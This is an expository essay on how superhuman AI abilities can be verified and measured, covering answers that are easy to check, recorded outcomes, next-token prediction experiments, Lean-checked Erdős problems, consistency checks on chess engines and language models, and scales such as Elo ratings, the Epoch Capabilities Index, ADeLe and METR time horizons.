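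A small but difficult maze takes thought to design and to escape, but anyone can see whether a robot has got out. Factorisation problems are also easy to check. The number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is the product of two primes, and finding them by trying every smaller prime would take more than ten million long divisions. Once somebody proposes 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, a schoolchild can check the answer with 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition. Such problems are also easy to make, because the examiner can start from the two primes. The examiner can therefore keep choosing longer primes, well after the problems have become too hard for any person, and still mark the answers.

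A small change to the question can make checking much harder. To confirm that a robot took the shortest way out, the examiner has to rule out all the other ways, a point Hernández-Orallo makes about route planners. A translated poem is even harder to check, because somebody has to read both versions and judge whether the translation works, and two good readers may disagree.

### Recorded facts

A record of what happened can supply the answer even if no person could have worked it out. In Hernández-Orallo's cancer example, the patient's later health shows whether the prediction was right. He also mentions that a measurement could replace human judgement. For example, researchers could label photographs of birds by testing the birds' DNA instead of asking someone to look at the pictures.

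Yampolskiy's list includes predicting a person's sex from an image of the retina, an ability that can be tested without a human standard. The patient's file records their sex, so researchers can score a program's predictions without knowing how men's and women's retinas differ, and without an eye specialist who can see the difference.

Suppose researchers test whether a program can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye, using 1,000 photographs of patients it has not seen before, half of them women. A program that guessed would get about 500 right, and would get more than 550 right less than once in a thousand tests. A program that got 900 right would clearly have found something in the photographs that indicates sex. If eye specialists then scored about 500 on the same set, the program's ability would be superhuman compared with theirs. That would not prove that people could never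 learn to do it, since specialists can find a patient's sex in the file and have no reason to practise.

The program might be using a clue that has nothing to do with the retina. If one clinic treated mostly women and used an unusual camera, the program could learn to associate that camera's photographs with women. It would then do well on new photographs from the same clinics and badly on photographs from elsewhere, so the researchers should test it on both.

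Records contain mistakes too, but these do less harm than the mistakes of people who label pictures by eye. A clerk's chance of entering the wrong sex does not depend on how hard the photograph is to read. Such errors lower the best possible score a little, but they do not favour programs that classify pictures the way people do.

A bigger drawback is that some predictions can't be checked until much later, or at all. A five-year prediction takes five years to check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that nobody can check a prediction that a suspect will reoffend if a judge then jails the suspect.

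### Predicting the next word

Any text can be used to test next-word prediction. The test taker sees the beginning of a passage and guesses the next word, and the guess is compared with the word in the text. A person wrote that word, but nobody has to judge whether the guess was right. Language models train on the same task, so it is a natural place to look for superhuman ability.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from web pages, showing them the correct one after each guess. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same material, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by today's standards, beat every participant. Seven people made more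 than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

Counting correct guesses does not measure how confident the predictor was. The usual measure that includes confidence is perplexity, where lower is better. It equals 2 to the power of L, where L is the average of −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the correct token. A predictor that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

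A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can do that for 50,000 tokens. In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people two tokens at a time, one from the real text and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. The ratios between these likelihoods are enough to calculate a probability. If someone thinks the correct token is twice as likely as a second token and four times as likely as a third, and there are no others, its probability is 1 / (1 + ½ + ¼), or about 57%. The researchers sampled likely alternatives to avoid asking about all 50,000. They estimated that people did worse than GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters.

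A widely cited claim held that people predicted text better than GPT-3, with a perplexity of about 12 compared with 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to an experiment in which people rated how human various sentences seemed. Other researchers had fitted a curve to those ratings and extended it far beyond the models they had tested. The claim therefore rested on human judgements of quality. When researchers compared people's predictions with the actual text, people did worse than language models.

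The size of the gap is uncertain. People do not naturally think in tokens, and the gap was much smaller when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. In the second experiment, participants had to choose among eleven probabilities from 1% to 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. That probably made people's perplexity look too high, although the sampling method tends to make it look too low. The first experiment is better evidence because it avoids both problems.

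*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people, which would help explain their lead but not negate it. It also notes that good prediction does not rule out poor planning, which limits what else can be inferred from the result. Writing a coherent sentence requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires weighing all the plausible ones, so GPT-2 could predict better than people even though it wrote worse.

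Accuracy at next-word prediction can exceed the human level, but its maximum is unknown. Writers often could have chosen another word, so even a perfect predictor would make mistakes. An accuracy of 56% could be close to the best possible or far from it.

### Open problems

Mathematics has many unsolved problems, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it. Checking a proof usually takes experts a long time. In the second round of a project called First Proof, 30 referees reviewed 39 AI-written submissions. Experts don't have to check each step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, because a small program called the kernel can do it.

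*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to test models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed or popularised them. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones he thought most interesting and difficult from 652 that remained unsolved. A model solves a conjecture by proving either it or its negation. A separate program then checks that the model has proved the exact statement it was given, not an easier one with altered definitions.

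No person had solved any of the problems when the test began, so the human baseline was zero out of 68. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, including about $20,000 for the official run.

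One of the three additional solutions concerns a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property, as in 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and the largest is only 7. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction reduced that fraction to about 0.22. Astra proved that, with enough numbers, it can be made as close to zero as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

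Anyone can check the four-number example by adding up its 16 possible selections, but only a proof can cover sets of every size. The kernel has checked Astra's proof, although Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians have not yet properly digested it. People can therefore know the answer is right before they fully understand why.

These solutions show that Astra solved problems people had not solved, but not that people could not solve them. Bloom notes that many Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Most of the 68 had received much attention for decades, so people's failure to solve them is stronger evidence that they could not. But no mathematician attempted them under the same limits, and Astra failed on 66 of them in the official run.

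Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the results, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a score for any model. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. As people publish solutions, later models may learn them in training, and examiners will have to drop those problems.

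A failure on this test is hard to interpret, because the model may have found a good argument without managing to write it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. The proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the prose version could cite. The scores may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability.

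Epoch AI has another set of open problems that does not require Lean. Each asks for a particular object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy for a program to check. Most open problems do not fit this form because they ask for a general proof. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems in its set have no such solution, so by that estimate even a perfect mathematician could score only 60% to 90%.

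### Where people still come into a formal proof

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that their system had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The proofs were valid, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. Some of the others were variants or parts of a problem.

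People also have to know that a problem is still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model had instead found existing solutions. The search was useful, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problems itself.

OpenAI's release of October 2026 was far larger, with 722 preprints on 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.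 They also report the failures, which announcements often leave out. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 groups, or about 6% of the problems it tried.

### Looking for contradictions

Sometimes an examiner has no record, text or proof to compare an answer with. Chess engines are demonstrably superhuman because they beat every human player, but no person is good enough to say whether an engine's rating of a position in the middle of a game is right. In such cases, Fluri and colleagues look for pairs of answers that cannot both be right. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

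They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine that rates positions from −1, a certain loss for the player about to move, to 1, a certain win. One of their checks uses forced moves:

1. Find a position in which White has only one legal move, perhaps because the king is in check and has a single square to go to.
2. Ask the engine to rate the position. Suppose it gives 0.6, so White is probably winning.
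3. Play the move. White had no choice, so the move cannot have changed who should win.
4. Ask for a rating of the new position. Black is now about to move, so the engine should give −0.6.
5. If it gives −0.1 instead, the two ratings differ by 0.5 once both are seen from White's side. At least one of them must be wrong by 0.25 or more.

The examiner still does not know which rating is wrong or what the true value is, but a beginner who knows the rules can carry out the check.

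Across 400,000 positions, Leela's ratings before and after a forced move differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of positions and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01% (roughly 40 positions). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns makes no difference to the game, but it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.5 on about 180 of 200,000 such boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate dropped to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

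Giving the engine eight times as much search made such failures three to six times rarer but did not eliminate them. Burden asks whether a chess system that beats a world champion but loses to an amateur is good at chess. Something similar has happened in Go, where researchers have beaten very strong programs with simple strategies designed against them. A system can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would recognise.

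Fluri and colleagues also tested language models, which in 2023 were not superhuman at the tasks tested. They asked GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two should add up to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Telling the model to consider both questions together reduced this to 2.9%. However, the share of cases in which it gave clearly different answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so reducing one kind of contradiction evidently does not make a model consistent in general.

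In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail. It refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it to the same suspects when the researchers made their criminal records worse. Lawyers might disagree about the right decision in any of these cases, but hardly anyone would defend both decisions together.

A contradiction proves that a system has made a mistake, but consistency does little to show that its answers are correct. An engine that rated every chess position 0 would pass all of these checks and be useless. Fluri and colleagues remark that it is quite possible "to fail consistently" when they discuss a weaker version of another engine, Stockfish.

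Consistency checks are most useful alongside a few answers that the examiner already knows. Suppose a calculator adds 5 to every product. It gives the same answer for 47 × 82 as for 82 × 47, and changing 47 to 48 correctly raises the answer by 82. An examiner who used only these two checks would never find the fault, however long the numbers were. A single question with a known answer, such as 0 × 82, would expose it.

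### Choosing the question and judging taste

Even when a machine's answer is easy to check, somebody has to think of the question. Researchers could have kept retinal photographs and patients' files together for decades without asking whether the photographs revealed the patients' sex. A program can generate endless random mazes or pairs of primes, which saves the examiner work and removes the limit on difficulty, but it tests only the ability its designer had in mind.

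Finding good questions is a separate ability that *FrontierMath Erdős* does not measure. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. A machine might also be superhuman at finding good questions, but no kernel can check whether a question was worth asking.

For some tasks, whether an answer is right depends on how people respond to it. Hernández-Orallo argues that a good translation should affect readers of the new language as the original affects its own readers. He suggests replacing human judges with machines that improve as they test, since people are inconsistent and expensive. But a machine judging translations would have to predict how readers respond, and only readers' actual responses could show whether its predictions were right.

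A machine could still translate a poem better than every human translator. If readers who did not know which version was which regularly preferred the machine's to the best translator's, that would be good evidence of a superhuman ability. The readers would not need to be able to translate the poem themselves, because they would be reporting their own reactions. But if the machine changed its translation in a way that no reader could notice, the test would not detect the change, and it is doubtful whether the change would be an improvement.

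## Scales that continue above the best human

Checking that an answer is right does not show how far a machine exceeds human ability. For multiplication, an examiner can report how many digits the machine can handle. Chess, science and programming have no such obvious unit, so researchers have invented units for them, though each has limits.

### Ratings from contests

Machines that play one another need no human standard. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this "peer confrontation" and points out that the results are relative to the other participants. The best-known way to turn such results into numbers is the Elo system, which chess organisations use. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and a player's expected score in a game is

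E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400)).

A player rated 200 points above the opponent should average 0.76 per game, one rated 400 points above should average 0.91, and one rated 800 points above should average 0.99. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for top players. A player rated 2,600 has an expected score of 0.24 against one rated 2,800, and so gains 7.6 rating points for a win.

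Chess ratings can extend above the best person's because engines can be rated on their games against other engines. An engine that averages 0.76 points per game against the world champion earns a rating 200 points above the champion's. A second engine that averages 0.76 against the first earns 200 more, even if it never plays a person. The highest human rating is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The top engines are rated about 3,600 on lists that enthusiasts compile from games between engines. If the two lists were directly comparable, Carlsen at his best would draw about three games in a hundred and lose the rest. But very few games connect the lists, so the true gap could be quite different.

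An Elo rating shows only how strong an engine is relative to other players, not how close it is to perfect play. If every rating rose by 1,000 points, the formula would predict the same results. The system also has a ceiling when good players draw with each other. In noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can always draw with a supercomputer, so games between them would give both the same rating. Chess engines have a milder version of this problem. If one engine wins two games in a hundred against another and draws the rest, it averages 0.51 points per game, a lead of only 7 Elo points. Engine testers therefore start many games from lopsided positions, which produce more wins.

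A single rating is also based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones. The Go programs that lost to simple strategies designed to beat them would have looked almost unbeatable from their ratings.

A contest adds little to a test of calculation because a better calculator, unlike a better chess player, does not make the task harder for its opponent. If the organiser sets ten-digit multiplications, a program that can multiply thousand-digit numbers and one that can multiply million-digit numbers will draw every time.

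### Models linked by shared benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per AI model. Epoch AI applies the Rasch model's formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each AI model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores together, so it can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link them. For example, suppose every slope is 1 and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and the newest model scores 88% on the hard one. A rise from 50% to 88% on either benchmark corresponds to 2 units of capability, so the newest model is 4 units above the old one.

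This calculation uses no human scores, so the scale has no special point at the human level. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as a day at 23°C is not 15% hotter than one at 20°C.

Epoch AI's index stops working when the best model gets full marks on every benchmark, because full marks set no upper limit on its capability. Epoch AI then has to add a harder benchmark that the model sometimes fails. The index also covers only the subjects that its benchmarks test. A model that learned to multiply thousand-digit numbers would not score any higher if no benchmark tested this.

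Elo ratings and the Epoch index both depend on which other players or models are in the pool. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, see this as a weakness because the population of AI models changes so fast. For example, researchers who used factor analysis to identify the main abilities of language models found different ones within a few months as new models came out.

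### Rating the task instead of the competitors

Zhou and his co-authors wanted a scale on which a model's score stays the same when new models are added. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses rubrics to rate each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Level 0 means no demand, and demand increases from level 1 to level 4. The top label, 5+, covers demands beyond the rubric's highest example, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026).

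One example is a well-known puzzle about false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look, the test-taker must realise that Sally does not know about the move. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

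To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot the model's success rate at each level. The ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. LLaMa-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences, and it got 62% of those questions right. If the examiners had included each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, the model's average would have dropped below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and so its ability, would have stayed the same.

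Microsoft's article about the method, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding. The levels also help predict which questions a model will get right. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Zhou and his co-authors' predictions averaged 0.84 across 15 models for familiar kinds of question, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks.

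The scales have no upper limit in principle, because someone can always write a rubric for level 7 or 8. But the battery has very few questions at level 5 or above, and the best models get many of those right. Some models still get ability estimates above 5, because the fitted curve extends beyond the data. To fit the curve, the researchers added an artificial point at level 20, where they assumed every model fails, and gave it half of the total weight. Estimates above 5 therefore depend a good deal on this assumption.

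ADeLe rates the length of a calculation separately from the quantitative reasoning it requires. Zhou and his co-authors discuss an exercise of ten easy additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. It is harder than a single addition but needs no more quantitative reasoning. They call this "amalgamation" and warn that it makes models look less able than they are. ADeLe records it on a scale called volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A thousand-digit multiplication would rate very high on volume and probably quite low on quantitative reasoning.

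This makes sense for explaining why a model failed. But an examiner looking for superhuman calculation wants to measure the ability to complete a million easy steps, and would have to look at the volume score. Word-for-word memory is covered less well, because it has no scale of its own. The designers left out working memory and processing speed, which they do not consider very informative about AI systems.

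### How many people in the world could do it

ADeLe's levels, like other criterion-referenced scores, cannot be compared across scales. To tie them to a human norm, Romero and colleagues define each level by the share p of the world's population that would succeed:

L = −log_B(p).

The base, B, is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. If B is 10, one person in ten can do a level-1 task and one in a hundred can do a level-2 task. ADeLe's original rule of thumb also used a base of 10, but its levels were half a step higher.

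Human performance can anchor a level only if at least one person in the world can do the task. If just one of 8.2 billion people can, p is 1 in 8.2 billion, and for B = 10 the level is about 9.9. Romero and colleagues found that different scales need different bases. They fitted the bases below by comparing the levels of test questions with estimates of how many people would answer correctly. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

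| Scale | Base | People who succeed at level 5 | Level that one person in the world reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33 million | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 1.5 million | 8.0 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,400 | 14 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 16 | 41 |

The formula fails beyond the last column. If nobody can do a task, p is zero and the level is infinite, no matter how hard the task is. IQ scores have an upper limit for the same reason.

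The researchers fitted the bases only to levels 1 to 5, so the high levels in the table are extrapolations. Level 41 in quantitative reasoning is hardly meaningful, since nobody has described what a question at that level would be like. A base as low as 1.7 more likely means that the questions rated as highly demanding were not much harder for people than the others. On the scale for understanding minds, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, which Romero and colleagues attribute to too few examples.

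The values of p are also uncertain, because language models estimated them. One question, from PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, was to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps and a formula. In the PISA sample, 19% answered correctly. The researchers gave a language model the question, that percentage and a description of the students, and asked it to estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly. The model was supposed to allow for factors such as differences in schooling, forgetting and ageing. Nobody has given the question to a random sample of people worldwide, so the researchers could not check the estimate against a measured figure.

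As a substitute, the researchers tested whether models could predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. This worked well on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests. The predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's results were used as the estimate.

On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. Their correlation with the true results was between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so the models' adjustments made the ranking of questions worse. The correlation was highest, at about 0.59, for a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, and fell to 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method fails predictably as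 cultural distance grows. That may be true, but most of the world's population lives outside the countries where it works.

This scale compares machines with the world population, which includes babies and people with dementia, so a machine can beat the typical person on it more easily than it could beat a healthy, educated adult.

Romero and colleagues compare their approach to James Watt's horsepower, which people now use for machines that no horse could match. An engine can have 1,000 horsepower because work adds up, so 1,000 horses can do 1,000 times the work of one. Their scale lacks this property because it is based on rarity, and no one can be twice as rare as the only such person in the world. Human working time does add up, so it is a better candidate for a unit that continues past the best person.

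### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, since task length is measured by how long people take.

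Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied METR's figures in October 2026, lists these values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon depends heavily on the required reliability. For Opus 4.6, raising the requirement from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of ten. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, 99% reliability would limit the model to tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. METR's tasks may not support this extrapolation, but it shows that a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability is far from 12 hours of work without error.

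The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is five times the estimate because METR has too few long tasks. Most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. If a model completes almost every task, METR never observes the length at which it fails half the time. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to design them, and skilled people have to spend days or weeks on each.

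The choice of tasks also affects shorter horizons. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

The choice of tasks can greatly change the measured time horizon, as multiplication shows. Ignoring the additions, a person doing one single-digit multiplication a second would need 278 hours to multiply a pair of thousand-digit numbers. A pair of million-digit numbers would take 10¹² seconds, or almost 32,000 years of continuous work. An ordinary computer program can do this in less than a second, so its horizon is at least that long on a test made up only of multiplication, though it has none on METR's software tasks.

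Suppose that a test has 100 tasks at each length, 60 of them multiplications and 40 of them programming. The multiplication program scores 60% at every length up to 32,000 years, so its success rate never falls to 50% in that range. If the designers replace 20 of the multiplications with programming tasks, it scores 40% at every length and has no time horizon. A time horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the model, and it is misleading to call it the length of task that the model can do in general.

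Human hours are a good unit within one type of task. For calculation, the examiner can work out the human time by counting steps, even when the work would take a human 32,000 years. The examiner can't do this for an unsolved mathematical problem, because nobody knows how long people would need to solve it or whether they ever would.

### Measures without people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does not refer to people at all. They define the intelligence of an agent, π, as

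Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum covers every environment μ in a set E.

- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer program could produce, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, so it measures how well the agent does there.
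- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. This is its Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.

An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, especially simple ones. The No Free Lunch theorem makes some weighting of this kind necessary. Hernández-Orallo defends favouring simplicity by arguing that real problems are produced by physical laws and living things, so they are more likely to contain patterns than a random string of bits.

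The formula gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. A program that sets random multiplications and rewards correct answers can be short, and asking for a thousand digits instead of ten adds only a few bits. The two versions therefore get similar weights, although no person could do the longer one in their head. An environment that rewards reciting *The Great Gatsby* has to contain the book, which would take roughly half a million bits even when compressed, so its weight is practically zero. An environment that shows the agent a long random text and then asks for it back has a short program, so memory for new text counts for far more than knowing a particular book.

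But even the multiplication environment would hardly affect the total. If its program is 200 bits long, its weight is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so perfect performance in it could change the score only around the sixtieth decimal place. Two agents could therefore differ enormously at long calculation and have almost the same score. The formula has no ceiling at the human level, but its maximum is 1, and an agent's score below that depends largely on the simplest environments.

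Nobody can compute the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, so someone could give multiplication a large weight by inventing a language in which a single short command produces the multiplication environment.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical test based on similar ideas in 2010. It uses a limited number of environments and a version of complexity that accounts for running time, which makes it computable. An agent that acts at random should average a reward of zero. The test starts with simple environments and short time limits, then moves to more complex environments when the agent does well and simpler ones when it does badly. The examiner can stop at any point, and a longer test gives a better estimate. A superhuman agent would keep receiving harder problems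 instead of reaching a maximum score.

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, gave a simplified version of a universal intelligence test to people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that records how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. His aim was a test that could place people, animals, machines and perhaps extraterrestrials on the same scale. One of his checks was whether the difference between the people's scores and the algorithm's matched the difference in intelligence one would expect.

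Q-learning scored about as well as the people on the test, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that it is as intelligent as a person. The environments were probably too simple to bring out what people are good at, such as using knowledge from one problem in another or dealing with other agents. Insa Cabrera's suggestions for future work include adapting the complexity better and adding social behaviour.

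The researchers could recognise this failure only because they already believed that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. Their check on the test therefore relied on a comparison with people, even though the formula does not. Nobody would have such a firm expectation about two systems far above the human level, so a bad ranking could easily go unnoticed.

### Ladders and profiles

A program that can only multiply is a hard case for all these measures. It is far beyond any person at one task and useless at everything else:

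| Measure | Unit | Where it stops | Result for the multiplication program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating in chess | Points, from results against opponents | When strong players nearly always draw | None, because it cannot play |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points between two reference models | When the best model has mastered every benchmark | Near the bottom |
| ADeLe | Level of demand at 50% success | At the hardest questions in the battery | Near zero on all 18 scales |
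| World population | Share of people who would succeed | When only one person would | Infinite for million-digit multiplication |
| Time horizon | Human working time at 50% success | At the longest tasks people have been timed on | None on software, at least 32,000 years on multiplication |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Weighted reward, up to 1 | In practice, nobody can compute it | Close to an agent that acts at random |

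Only the entries for multiplication alone show the superhuman ability. Any measure that combines many tasks into one number hides it, even if the measure has no ceiling at the human level.

*The next Turing tests*, an article that Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and five co-authors published in *Science* in August 2026, objects to treating AI progress as a single ladder that leads to human-level and then superhuman intelligence. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, the seven co-authors want evaluators to ask whether a system's profile of abilities, strengths and weaknesses suits a particular role, whether working with the system empowers people or makes them lose skills, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. These are good questions, but evaluators cannot answer them with a measure of ability.

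The case for reporting profiles rather than single scores is largely arithmetical. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, their order is clear. Otherwise, the order depends on how much weight each ability gets. A model at level 5 in knowledge and level 3 in reasoning ties with a model at level 3 in knowledge and level 5 in reasoning if the two abilities count equally, and a slight change in the weights can put either model ahead. A very large superhuman ability makes the weights harder to choose. If the average includes the number of digits a system can multiply, calculators will outscore everything else, but if the designers cap that number at the human level, the score no longer reflects the calculators' advantage.

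Real models have differently shaped profiles. Zhou and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on knowledge, while models that write out their reasoning did better on logic, quantities and understanding minds. Some small reasoning models therefore scored higher than much larger models on some scales and lower on others.

A single number is still easier to remember than 18, and it is convenient for following progress over time or choosing between similar models. The Epoch index is reasonable for those uses. Publishing the profile alongside the overall score would keep this convenience and let readers see the differences between scores that the average hides.

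A profile can include only the abilities that somebody thought to measure, so it needs room for new entries. Each ability can have its own scale. The entry for calculation could give the number of digits the system can multiply with 99% reliability, the time it takes and the tools it uses. The entry for memory could give the number of books the system can reproduce word for word and how much of each book's opening it needs to be shown first.
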